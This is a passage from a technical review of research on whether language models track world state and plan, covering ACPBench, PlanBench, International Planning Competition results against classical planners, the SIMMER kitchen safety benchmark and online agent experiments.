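This is one half when ability equals difficulty, and it approaches 1 as ability increases. If a question requires $K$ abilities together, each has its own difficulty and the probabilities multiply:

$$p = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \sigma(\theta_k - b_k)$$

Strength in one ability then can't make up for weakness in another. If a model would meet the first requirement of a question with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, its probability of success is the product, 0.09. In the rival version of the theory, which adds the abilities before applying $\sigma$, the strength and the weakness cancel out and the model succeeds half the time.

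The formula allows any number of abilities. The evidence for using two is how well each version predicts answers that Huang and colleagues held back when fitting it. The prediction error was 0.357 with one ability, 0.353 with two that add up, and 0.325 with two that multiply. A third and fourth ability reduced it only to 0.321 and 0.319. Standard criteria that penalise extra parameters also favour two abilities that multiply. But the practical difference is modest, because the share of held-back answers predicted correctly rose only from 84.7% to 86.1%. The comparison also uses only 27 combinations of model and condition, which is few for estimating the difficulty of 1,040 questions.

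Validation, progression and applicability are difficult mainly along the first dimension, which Huang and colleagues call operational reasoning. Reachability, landmarks and action reachability are difficult along the second, structural enumeration. Applicability is fairly hard on both. The two abilities responded very differently to scale and reasoning:

| Change | Operational reasoning | Structural enumeration |
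|---|---|---|
| One unit more of log model size | +4.34 | +0.07 |
| Chain of thought instead of direct answer | +1.81 | −0.39 |
| Scratchpad instead of direct answer | +1.97 | −1.19 |

Bigger models that reason for longer are better at judging which actions they can take now and what those actions will change, but hardly better at working out what could ever happen. If this holds generally, an agent might avoid actions whose preconditions aren't met and still reach dead ends.

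To find out what goes wrong, Huang and colleagues used a classical planner to compute every reachable fact and put the complete list in the prompt. This raised Qwen3.5-27B's reachability score from 57% to 70%, while a partial list lowered it to 37%. When the model had to write its own program to compute the list, it scored 35%, mostly because its programs encoded the problem incorrectly. Huang and colleagues infer that the model can read such a list but can't produce one. This is convincing for reachability, but the complete list didn't help with landmarks (54% before, 52% after) and helped little with action reachability (7% before, 10% after). It's therefore less clear that the model fails at all three tasks because it lacks the same ability.

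The second dimension may partly reflect the format of the questions, since the models could often select a right answer that they failed to produce. Average accuracy on action reachability was 3% with open-ended questions and 66% with multiple choice, where guessing would give 25%. For applicability, the figures were 16% and 79%.

Some evidence also goes against the idea that structural enumeration barely improves. In Kokel and colleagues' results, o1-preview scored about twice as high as GPT-4o on both reachability and landmarks. The two models differ in more than their reasoning, and better operational reasoning might account for part of the gain, but the gain is large for questions that reasoning supposedly doesn't help with. Huang and colleagues tested no models above 27 billion parameters and left out proprietary systems such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, so the flat trend might not continue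 in much larger models.

### When the activations hold a better answer than the output

A model's activations might also contain the right answer when its output is wrong. Huang and colleagues tested this by showing Qwen3.5 models a candidate answer and asking whether it was valid. They compared each model's response with the prediction of a probe on its activations. Averaged over model sizes and conditions, the probe was right 66% of the time and the models 50%. In 32% of cases only the probe was right, and in 16% only the model was.

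The gap between the probe and the model was widest for progression. The probe judged 88% of progression candidates correctly, and in 45% of cases it was right and the model was wrong. For landmarks and action reachability, the probe judged only about 58% correctly, which suggests that the activations contained less knowledge about them.

The comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on labelled examples of valid and invalid answers. The models' 50% is also low compared with their average accuracy on ordinary yes/no questions in the same study, which ranged from about 62% to 85% depending on the kind of question. The difference may come from how the experiment asked for the verdicts, in which case better prompting could close part of the gap with the probe. Still, at least for the effects of actions, a wrong answer in text is weaker evidence than it seems that the model doesn't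 know the right one.

### Predicting what the environment will do next

A progression question asks only which facts change. It is more demanding to have a model write out what the environment will report after an action, in effect playing the part of the simulator. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) splits this into two stages. After action $a$, the environment moves from state $s$ to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$, and then produces an observation $o$ with probability $\Omega(o \mid s')$. Adding up over every state that could result gives the chance of each observation:

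$$P(o \mid s, a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\,\Omega(o \mid s')$$

A language model receives only a description of $s$. If that description omits a fact the outcome depends on, even perfect knowledge of the rules won't produce the right prediction.

$T$ also covers both the changes an action makes directly and those that then happen on their own. Turning on a tap changes the tap, and the cup underneath then fills without further action. Standard planning domains have only direct changes, because anything not listed in an action's effects stays the same. A model could therefore get every ACPBench question right and still not expect the cup to overflow.

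Wang, Todd and colleagues tested both kinds in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024), using a large set of state changes from text games. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), even the strongest models of the time were only modestly accurate when something substantial changed. They did especially badly on changes caused by the environment and on tasks that required arithmetic.

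*From Word to World* repeated the exercise in 2025 with newer models, though it gives a single score for both kinds of change. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the environment's actual response exactly. SciWorld simulates simple science experiments, and TextWorld generates text adventures. The figures are percentages:

| Model | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
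| GPT-5, no examples | 35.1 | 13.1 | 9.2 | 46.1 |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67.1 | 49.4 | 44.3 | 65.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 64.7 | 56.8 | 17.7 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0 | 73.1 | 49.1 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training on the environments | 99.9 | 98.6 | 70.6 | 79.1 |

GPT-5 can hardly have learned the physics of a household from three examples. Much of its improvement must come from learning how the game words its responses, so its scores without examples are a poor measure of what it knows. The small trained model's near-perfect results also need qualifying. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, it received a full description of the initial state, including things an agent wouldn't see. It did much worse in TextWorld, where it didn't receive this description, although TextWorld also allows several wordings for the same state, which may have lowered its score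 too.

In WebShop, the obstacle is that nobody could infer which products a search will return. GPT-4o's simulated action sequences, replayed in the real shop, reached 56% of its normal success rate. When the experimenters supplied real search results at the start, the sequences reached nearly 100% of that rate.

In τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, the next state includes whatever the user says next, which is harder to predict than a search engine's output. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trained a model to predict the next state in this benchmark, and the model learned to consider several plausible replies before settling on one. Since the user could plausibly say several things, it would make no sense to require the prediction to match the actual reply exactly.

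*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) tests models on websites in a way that avoids the problem of wording. A model describes the page it expects after an action. A second model, which sees neither the action nor the original page, uses the description to choose between the true next page and a page that a different action led to. Guessing would be right half the time. The second model chose correctly in 49% of cases when GPT-4o, by then an old model, wrote the descriptions, and in 63% when the small Qwen3-8B wrote them. Training Qwen3-8B to reproduce the full structure of the next page lowered its score to 48%, whereas training it to write descriptions that tell the two pages apart raised it to 81%. A long description that is almost entirely accurate can still omit the one change that matters, so this test measures both whether a model knows the effect of an action and whether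 its description picks out that effect.

### From answering a question to acting on the answer

A correct answer to an isolated question shows that a model can apply a rule when the prompt describes the current state and asks about the rule. An agent in the middle of a task must work out the state from a long record of actions and observations, and must check preconditions without being told to. Its job is easier in one respect, because it needs to find only one useful applicable action rather than list every applicable action.

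A model can answer well about single steps and still do poorly on questions about several steps. *ProRAC* (2025) reports GPT-4o's multiple-choice scores in the ferry domain, apparently for ten questions of each kind. The model scored 90% on applicability and 100% on progression, but only 40% on validation, which mostly consists of applying those two skills repeatedly.

Two models can predict an environment's responses about equally well but differ greatly in how well they act in it. According to *From Word to World*, GPT-4o-mini predicted 64% of ALFWorld's responses exactly when given three examples, and GPT-5 predicted 67%. As agents, GPT-4o-mini solved 8% of the tasks and GPT-5 solved 91%. This measure of prediction doesn't capture what makes GPT-5 so much better at the tasks.

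Predictions can help an agent that sees them when it chooses an action. In the website study, GPT-4o completed 21.8% of tasks when it picked the best of five actions it had proposed, and 28.5% when it also saw a trained model's prediction of where each would lead. It is less certain that an agent uses such knowledge unprompted. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, investigated this by training Qwen2.5-7B to predict ALFWorld's responses. A copy trained on the true response to each action then predicted 57% of outcomes correctly, while a copy trained on real responses to other actions predicted 27%.

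With a list of permitted actions in the prompt, the two copies did almost equally well as agents, solving 37% and 35% of tasks per attempt, compared with 11% before training. Without the list, the copy with the better predictions did worse, with actions failing at 65% of steps, against 50% for the other copy. Better predictions therefore didn't make its actions more likely to execute. The higher failure rate may not mean that learning the true effects made the agent worse at respecting preconditions, because the failures include badly written commands as well as precondition violations.

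Che and colleagues print a step taken by the copy that learned from the wrong responses. The agent was standing at an open microwave, holding an apple it had to heat. It reasoned that the microwave wouldn't work because there was no apple inside, considered using the stove, and then tried the microwave anyway, "just in case". The game accepted the command and the agent later completed the task. This agent would have got a question about whether the action was applicable wrong, even though it chose the right action.

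## Complete plans checked by a validator

In offline planning, a model writes a complete plan without feedback, and a validator such as VAL then checks it. Researchers have used this test since 2022 to argue about whether language models can plan at all. Early models failed it badly, but the best models of early 2026 did about as well as specialised planning programs.

### The claim that language models can't plan

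The argument began with PlanBench, whose main test has 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks and shortest solutions of 2 to 16 actions. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 34% of them in 2023. In another PlanBench test, the model receives a state and an executable sequence of actions and must give the resulting state. Valmeekam and colleagues found that GPT-4 got only 32% of these right, although it didn't have to search for a plan. GPT-4 therefore probably struggled with planning at least partly because it had trouble tracking the state.

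Writing down the state hardly helped GPT-4 plan. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) gave it a worked example that listed, for every action, the state before it, the reason its preconditions held and the state after it. GPT-4 had to answer in the same format, and it solved 36% of the tasks. Of 50 human volunteers, 39 (78%) wrote a valid plan for a task from the same set. The other 11 all included an action whose preconditions were not met.

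Changing the names had a much larger effect. In one version of the tasks, "pick up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast" and "hand empty" became "harmony". Without a worked example, GPT-4 solved 210 of the 600 tasks with their ordinary names, one with the misleading names, and none with random strings as names. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was matching patterns, because reasoning from the stated rules shouldn't depend on names. The volunteers never saw the renamed tasks, which people would surely find harder too. But that difficulty doesn't explain a later result as easily. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) told GPT-4 how to translate the misleading names back into the ordinary ones, and it still solved only 10%.

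Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) concluded in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that language models cannot plan by themselves. They thought models could still supply rough knowledge and propose candidate plans for an outside verifier to check. The same group explained the many reports of successful planning by saying that a model drafting a wedding plan, for example, needs to know what people do at weddings, and that its reader rarely checks whether each step makes the next one possible.

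OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, weakened this position within months. Valmeekam and colleagues reported that it solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld tasks, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier model, Llama 3.1 405B. It also solved 52.8% of the tasks with misleading names and 37.3% of those with random strings, where no earlier model had reached 5%. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar gap in Logistics, a domain in which trucks and planes deliver packages: 94% with ordinary names and 52% with random strings.

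o1-preview solved 23.6% of 110 larger Blocksworld tasks, which had 6 to 20 blocks. This may understate its ability, because the amount of reasoning it produced levelled off on harder tasks, which suggests a cap set by OpenAI. Its results on impossible tasks are harder to explain this way. In 100 tasks, an added requirement made the goal unreachable. o1-preview recognised this in 27 of them but wrote a full plan in 54. Any such plan must violate a precondition or miss the goal, so the model must have lost track of something while writing it.

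### What was wrong with GPT-4's plans

A model's plan can fail because the model forgets preconditions, forgets what its actions undo, or never gets near the goal. A success rate alone doesn't separate these failures, so Valmeekam and colleagues rechecked GPT-4's Blocksworld plans under looser rules, which classical planners use to estimate how hard a task is. One rule ignores delete effects, so a fact that becomes true stays true. Another ignores preconditions, so the agent can carry out any action in any state.

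Take the faulty plan from the worked example, in which the agent unstacks A from B, picks up B and stacks it on C without first putting A down. If the check ignores deletes, "hand empty" stays true after the agent unstacks A. The agent can then pick up B, and the plan passes. It also passes if the check ignores preconditions, because nothing stops the agent from picking up B with a full hand. (It ends in an absurd state in which the hand is empty and also holding A.) Other faulty plans give different results:

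| Plan for putting B on C | Normal rules | Deletes ignored | Preconditions ignored | Both ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstack A, put down A, pick up B, stack B on C | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The same without "put down A" | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Only "stack B on C" | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| The correct plan, then unstack B from C | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Unstack A, put down A | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

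When the check ignores both, it tests only whether each goal fact was true at the start or some action in the plan adds it. About 39% of GPT-4's plans failed even this test. Those plans left out an action that the goal required, so failure to track the hand can't be the whole explanation. State tracking could still be the problem, since a model that wrongly tracks B as already on C would also leave out the action that puts it there.

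With prompts in plain English, about 34% of the plans were valid. If the 39% figure also holds for those prompts, roughly a quarter of the plans contained everything the goal required but failed because of a precondition or a delete effect. The faulty plan above is one of these.

A model can also get better at respecting preconditions without solving more tasks. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024), in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, trained a language model on 4,000 example plans per domain. In one variant, the model learned to write the preconditions before each action and the effects after it. This chain-of-thought training made its plans more likely to be executable, but not more likely to be valid. Writing out states might likewise have made GPT-4's plans more likely to be executable without affecting its success rate.

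### Frontier models against classical planners

The strongest evidence that language models can now plan comes from Corrêa and colleagues. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that models were unlikely to have seen the solutions. Most of these tasks are far larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. Each model received the PDDL files, example plans from two other domains and a short checklist, which included a reminder that every action must be applicable. The model had one attempt per task and no tools, and VAL checked its plan.

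The opponents were LAMA, a standard baseline, and two winners of the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. Each had 30 minutes per task. Scorpion Maidu was the best of the three, with 234 of the 360 tasks, ahead of DecStar with 227 and LAMA with 204. The table compares it with two language models. The figures are tasks solved out of 45, and the arrows lead from ordinary names to random strings:

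| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 → 12 | 34 → 31 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 38 → 33 | 44 → 40 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 21 | 10 → 3 | 25 → 18 |
| Miconic (an elevator) | 45 | 35 → 28 | 36 → 35 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 31 | 14 → 10 | 16 → 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 → 7 | 15 → 14 |
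| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 → 38 | 45 → 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 → 21 | 30 → 34 |
| **Total out of 360** | **234** | **205 → 152** | **245 → 231** |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu is too small to mean much. Gemini solved four more Transport tasks with random strings than with ordinary names. Obfuscation is unlikely to have helped, so differences of a few tasks per domain are probably chance. Its results relative to the planner also varied by domain. It solved nearly twice as many tasks as the planner in Childsnack, where the same pattern of actions repeats for each child, but only half as many in Rovers.

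Scores have risen over time by much more than chance could explain. GPT-3.5 solved no tasks. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, solved 20 tasks with ordinary names and none with random strings. GPT-5, released four months later, solved 205 with ordinary names and 152 with random strings. No one appears to have published results on these tasks for models newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these scores probably understate what the best current models can do.

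### Whether the models recognised the puzzles

Replacing the names in a domain with random strings doesn't hide it completely, because its structure remains. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it often identified the domain. For example, it recognised Sokoban from the grid and the pushing. It consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. In the domains it recognised, it may have used strategies from its training data.

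Corrêa and colleagues argue that this can't be the main explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only seven tasks in the four domains it didn't recognise. Their results for the other models complicate the picture. Adding up the scores for each group of domains gives these totals, again from ordinary names to random strings:

| Domains | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four that Gemini recognised | 104 → 97 | 73 → 43 | 50 → 12 |
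| The four that it did not | 141 → 134 | 132 → 109 | 107 → 81 |

Scores fell far more for GPT-5 (41%) and DeepSeek R1 (76%) in the domains that Gemini recognised. Names seem to matter most in these domains, perhaps because the domains are familiar. Gemini may have avoided similar losses by recognising the puzzle, so its scores there are weak evidence that it plans from the bare rules. The other four domains provide better evidence, and Gemini kept 95% of its score in them.

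Recognising a domain gives the model a routine that works, but the model still has to produce a plan for a new task, which can contain hundreds of objects.

### How much state a long plan requires

Several of the valid plans in this experiment meet every precondition for more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 does so for 1,729. Because errors compound, a model would have to get about 99.8% of steps right to complete 300 without a mistake half the time. These models can therefore act consistently with the state over long stretches without any feedback, which means they track it in the behavioural sense of the term.

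However, a long plan may require the model to track very little. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually moves every block to the table before building the goal. As long as it clears towers from the top down and builds them from the bottom up, every action's preconditions will be met. The model first has to reconstruct the towers from a scrambled list of facts, which is difficult with hundreds of blocks, but after that it only has to keep track of its place in the routine.

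GPT-5's longest plan may be similar. It comes from Miconic, in which an elevator delivers up to 470 passengers. In the standard version of this domain, the elevator can go to any floor in one action, so carrying passengers one at a time takes at most four actions each: go to the passenger's floor, let them in, go to their destination and let them out. For 470 passengers, that is at most 1,880 actions. LAMA solved every Miconic task in at most 1,438 actions, so GPT-5's plan was at least 291 actions longer than necessary. That extra length would fit a simple routine that only needs to track the elevator's current floor and which passengers remain.

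Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested what happens when a simple routine is no longer the best one. They gave Gemini 3 Pro Blocksworld tasks in which it had to dig out target blocks from many towers and stack them. In the basic version, each tower contains one target and the bottom block of the new tower is already in place. If $d(b)$ is the number of blocks on top of target $b$, and there are $n$ targets, the shortest plan has length

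$$C = \sum_{b} 2\,d(b) + 2(n-1)$$

Each covering block takes two actions, one to unstack it and one to put it down, and each target after the bottom one takes two more. The sum has a separate term for each target because work on one tower never affects another. The model can therefore write a perfect plan for even 100 targets while hardly updating the state, since it can read nearly everything off the initial state.

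Gemini 3 Pro produced shortest plans for some tasks with more than 100 targets. It also solved large tasks when the researchers rewrote Blocksworld as an abstract puzzle about graphs, although it began to fail earlier. They then put two targets in each tower, so that the order of digging mattered. The success rate stayed at about 58%, but the share of tasks solved with the shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%, and valid plans were typically 25–35% longer than necessary. The model still respected the preconditions, but it seems to have fallen back on a cruder routine. (The 21% also means that only about a third of the valid plans in the basic version were optimal, which is hard to square with the paper's claim that the model tracks the optimum with "near-perfect precision".)

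Bohnet and colleagues also write that frontier models solved Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks and plans of up to 1,194 steps. They misread Corrêa and colleagues, who report that the largest task had 477 blocks and that LAMA's longest plan had 1,194 steps.

It's also unclear where the tracking happens. A reasoning model can write out the state after each action before giving its final plan, and VAL checks only the plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on obfuscated tasks than on ordinary ones, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. For a 300-step plan, this limit allows about 218 tokens per action, which is enough to note what each action changed but probably not enough to list the positions of 100 blocks after each one. So the model may write down part of the state and keep the rest in its activations, or it may rely on a routine that makes most of the state irrelevant.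 A version of Blocksworld with room for only a few blocks on the table would be a better test, because the model couldn't start by putting every block on the table.

### What remains of the dispute

A model that solves 231 large competition tasks from rules written in random strings is planning by any ordinary standard, so we can no longer say flatly that language models can't plan. Corrêa and colleagues therefore consider the question nearly settled. Yet in July 2026, Huang and colleagues described language models as brittle planners, citing work from 2024 and 2025. Their own experiments used models with at most 27 billion parameters, so the two groups are partly talking about different models.

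A narrower version of the sceptical position still holds. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 115 of the 360 tasks, and language models cannot guarantee that a plan is valid, which is why Kambhampati and colleagues wanted an outside verifier. Classical planners also solve many of these tasks in seconds on a single processor core, and they cost a tiny fraction as much to run.

Models may also still struggle to recognise impossible goals. Corrêa and colleagues counted only valid plans, so their experiment doesn't test whether a model recognises when no valid plan exists. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) did test this. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it planned offline, but the systems recognised unsolvable tasks in fewer than 10% of episodes. The four models tested included Gemini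 2.0 Flash-Lite, which was old and small by then, so the result may not apply to the strongest models.

### Executable plans that do harm

VAL checks a plan only against what someone has written in the domain file. In a real kitchen, a plan can go wrong in many other ways. In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) simulated some of them in a symbolic kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects taken from online recipes. They gave models 100 cooking tasks that required about 27 actions on average. A program executed each plan, checked its actions' preconditions and tracked things like contamination.

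They call a precondition violation an immediate failure because it would stop the agent. A latent failure breaks no precondition but spoils the result. Suppose an agent slices raw chicken on a cutting board, cooks the chicken, then slices vegetables for a salad on the same unwashed board. Every action's preconditions are met, since slicing requires a knife and a board but not a clean board. But the raw chicken contaminates the vegetables through the board, so the salad is unsafe.

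In the planning formalism, whether this plan is valid depends on the goal. It is valid if the goal is only to serve a salad, but if the salad must also be safe, the plan is executable without being valid. The error is also irreversible, because once the vegetables touch the board, no available action leads to a safe salad made from them. Cooking them would make them safe, but they would no longer be a salad. Replanning whenever an action fails does not help, because no action fails.

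Lu and colleagues tested six models in March 2026, first with an ordinary planning prompt and then with one that told the model to simulate the consequences of each step before committing to it. The figures are percentages of plans, and the arrows lead from the ordinary prompt to the simulation prompt. The last column follows from their figures for plans with any failure:

| Model | Immediate failure | Latent failure | Irreversible failure | Latent failure but no immediate one |
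|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74 → 38 | 56 → 17 | 24 → 14 | 13 → 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66 → 75 | 32 → 24 | 20 → 21 | 17 → 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85 → 35 | 29 → 20 | 28 → 16 | 4 → 13 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96 → 62 | 48 → 35 | 36 → 30 | 3 → 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 → 99 | 52 → 43 | 45 → 43 | 1 → 1 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 → 99 | 46 → 37 | 34 → 37 | 0 → 0 |

Up to 56% of plans contained latent failures, but most of those plans also violated a precondition. The program records a violation and continues, whereas a real agent would have had to stop. Only 13% of GPT-5.4's plans were executable throughout and still harmful. For Claude Opus 4.6, this share rose from 4% to 13% with the simulation prompt, because many more of its plans became executable. Latent failures therefore matter more as agents get better at satisfying preconditions.

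The rates of immediate failure seem surprisingly high compared with the results of Corrêa and colleagues. The most common failure was violating the agent's physical limits, for example by grabbing an egg while holding a bowl. This is the full-hand mistake from Blocksworld, and the models made it even though the prompt stated that the agent can hold only one object. One likely cause is that the models had little opportunity to reason. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.4 ran at low reasoning effort and Claude Opus 4.6 ran without extended thinking.

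This also makes the benefit of simulating consequences hard to measure. Lu and colleagues report that it cut latent failures by up to 72%, which is the drop in failures per plan for Claude Opus 4.6. The share of its plans with at least one latent failure fell less, from 29% to 20%. More importantly, when they changed the prompt, they also raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort to high and switched on Claude's extended thinking. The new prompt also named specific hazards, such as using one cutting board for raw meat and vegetables, so the models no longer had to identify them.

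An ablation on GPT-5.4 helps separate these influences. Telling the model to track the state reduced immediate failures from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan but left latent failures almost unchanged, at 1.11 before and 1.13 after. Telling it to check for hazards halved latent failures, to 0.55, and barely affected immediate ones. It seems that GPT-5.4 could track the facts it was told to track, such as what the agent is holding, but didn't track contamination on its own.

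In this respect, SIMMER is the opposite of an obfuscation test, which removes everything except the stated rules. SIMMER's latent failures depend on what the stated rules leave out. The definition of "put on", for example, covers the object's new location and the now-empty hand, but not the spread of bacteria by contact. A model can know about this only from the meaning of words like "raw chicken". Some of the unstated rules are also debatable, such as washing eggs before cracking them, which many cooks never do. Part of the latent failure rate therefore reflects disagreement about what a good plan includes, rather than a failure to track the state.

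When GPT-5.4 acted step by step with ReAct and received updates on the state of the kitchen, immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.06 per plan, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. The simulator reported every unmet precondition but did not report contamination, and the extra actions the agent took to recover from errors created more chances to spread it.

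## Agents acting step by step in a simulator

An agent that acts one step at a time can look at the world between actions, but it doesn't always do better than a model that writes its whole plan in advance. In the simulated kitchen, GPT-5.4 violated far fewer preconditions when it acted step by step and received updates on the state. The advantage can disappear when agents have to ask for the state themselves. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested four older models this way, and each solved fewer tasks acting step by step than planning in advance.

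### A simulator that confirms actions without describing them

The 50 tasks come from five domains. Blocksworld, Logistics and Gripper are standard. In Gripper, a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms. In the two new domains, the agent assigns traffic to servers or patients to hospital beds. A hidden PDDL file determines which actions are applicable, while the model sees only English descriptions of the rules. Forty tasks have a solution, with shortest plans of 2 to 63 actions. The other ten are impossible, for example because the destination city has no truck.

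Online, the agent can make three kinds of calls. An inspecting call returns information, such as the rules for each action or the full list of facts that are currently true, without changing anything. An acting call carries out an action if its preconditions hold, and otherwise ends the episode in failure. A final call declares that the agent has reached the goal or that the task has no solution. If the agent writes a command incorrectly, such as by naming a server that doesn't exist, it gets an error message and can continue. The experiment therefore separates precondition violations from badly written commands, unlike the ALFWorld ablations.

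After a successful action, the simulator reports only that it executed the action and how many steps the agent has taken. This is close to the ablation missing from ALFWorld, which would replace reports such as "You pick up the knife 1" with "OK". The agent has to work out the effects of its actions or use a call to look.

In one task, two servers each handle one bucket of traffic, and a third bucket is waiting. The agent must move all three buckets to server 1 and switch off server 2. A server must have zero load before the agent can switch it off, so an agent that starts by switching off server 2 fails immediately. GPT-4o with ReAct solved this task in eight calls. It read the task, the rules and the state, carried out the four actions of the shortest plan, and declared success. It never checked the state after its first action, but its written thoughts reflected the changes. For example,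 it wrote that it had removed the second bucket from server 2 and now had to assign it to server 1.

### Lower success online than offline

Most episodes were less successful. The table gives the percentage of the 40 solvable tasks each model solved. No online method did better than ReAct for any model.

| Model | Offline, direct answer | Offline, best prompt | Online, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 77.5 | 40.0 |
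| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0 | 65.0 | 32.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0 | 25.0 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5 | 27.5 | 7.5 |

With only 40 tasks, the margins of error are wide, but GPT-4o's drop from 77.5% to 40% is too large to be chance. Precondition violations caused 84% of the online failures. Agents rarely queried the state before acting, although their instructions advised them to do so when unsure. They averaged 5.8 actions and 0.5 state queries per episode, and only 7.3% of actions followed a fresh query. In 58% of the episodes in which an agent acted, it never queried the state.

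These figures are less bad than they sound. The tasks are deterministic and the descriptions complete, so an agent that tracked the state perfectly would not need to check it. If it read the state once and then carried out a flawless ten-action plan, only the first action, or 10% of the total, would directly follow a reading. Violations also occur offline, where they account for 89% of failed plans. They appear in 46–64% of all offline plans, depending on the prompt, and in 66–68% of online episodes.

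Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also tried two additions to ReAct, but neither improved on the plain version. In one, the model wrote itself a short lesson after every badly written command. In the other, a second call to the same model reviewed each proposed action and could reject it. The review was based only on the same history the agent had, and 66% of episodes still ended in a violation, compared with 67% without it. The reviews also used up calls, so 15% of episodes ran out of budget, compared with 0.6% under plain ReAct.

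The systems correctly identified impossible tasks as unsolvable in 32 of 360 episodes (8.9%). The rate was about the same online (10 of 120) as offline (22 of 240). More than half of the offline successes came from a single Gripper task in which neither gripper can ever pick up a ball, so the obstacle is visible at the start. About nine in ten online misses ended with the agent attempting an inapplicable action. Only one of the 1,440 episodes on solvable tasks ended with a false claim that no plan existed.

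### Why acting online need never be worse

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that their simulator can't be to blame for the gap. Take any offline planner and build an online agent around it as follows:

1. The agent makes a fixed set of $c$ inspecting calls, which together reveal everything in the offline task description.
2. It runs the offline planner internally on that description and gets a plan $\pi$.
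3. It carries out the actions of $\pi$ one by one, without looking at the state again.
4. It declares that it has reached the goal.

The simulator starts from the same initial state as the offline validator and applies the same rules, and nothing in it is random. Every action that was applicable offline is therefore applicable online, and the episode ends in the same final state. If the planner says the task is unsolvable, the agent says so too. It succeeds whenever the planner does, as long as it has enough calls. With $|\pi|$ as the length of the plan and $K$ as the budget, this means

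$$c + |\pi| + 1 \le K$$

In these tasks, $c$ is 4, and $K$ is the larger of 20 and three times the length of the shortest plan. For a task that takes 14 actions, the agent would use 19 of its 42 calls. Every successful offline plan in the experiment was short enough to meet the condition.

The proof shows that a good online agent exists, but not that ReAct will turn a model into one. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think the most likely cause of the gap is overconfidence, meaning that agents commit to one action at a time before they have a complete plan and rely on beliefs about the state that they rarely check. They point out that the lack of checking can't be the whole explanation, because offline planners don't check anything. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) supports the claim about early commitment. In deterministic environments, models that chose one step at a time left the correct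 path early and rarely recovered, while methods that looked ahead stayed on it much longer.

Still, this explanation has not been tested in the simulator. One test would be to make the agent write a full plan before its first action. A more mundane possible explanation is that the task is presented differently online. The offline model gets a single description, while the agent has to assemble it from several calls. In the server task, the offline description explicitly requires server 1 to process all three buckets, whereas the online overview calls for consolidating traffic onto one server "if possible". The proof requires only that an agent could reconstruct the offline description, but a weak model might fail to do so.

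The results also depend on the choice of models and rules. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024 and the two Gemini models from early 2025. None is a reasoning model, because the experiment tested prompting methods designed for models without reasoning training. Offline planning has improved a lot since then, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has solved 245 of 360 competition tasks. Each combination of model and method ran only once per task. A single inapplicable action ended the episode, so agents could not learn from a failed attempt, which is the main advantage of acting online.

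### When the agent sees the state and can try again

In *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (2026), Göbel, Lorang and colleagues removed both obstacles. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from late 2025, 102 Blocksworld tasks from planning competitions, with three minutes for each. After every action, the simulator returned the new state. The agent could also request a list of all applicable actions or reset the task. For comparison, the same model wrote complete plans offline and started over whenever a validator rejected one.

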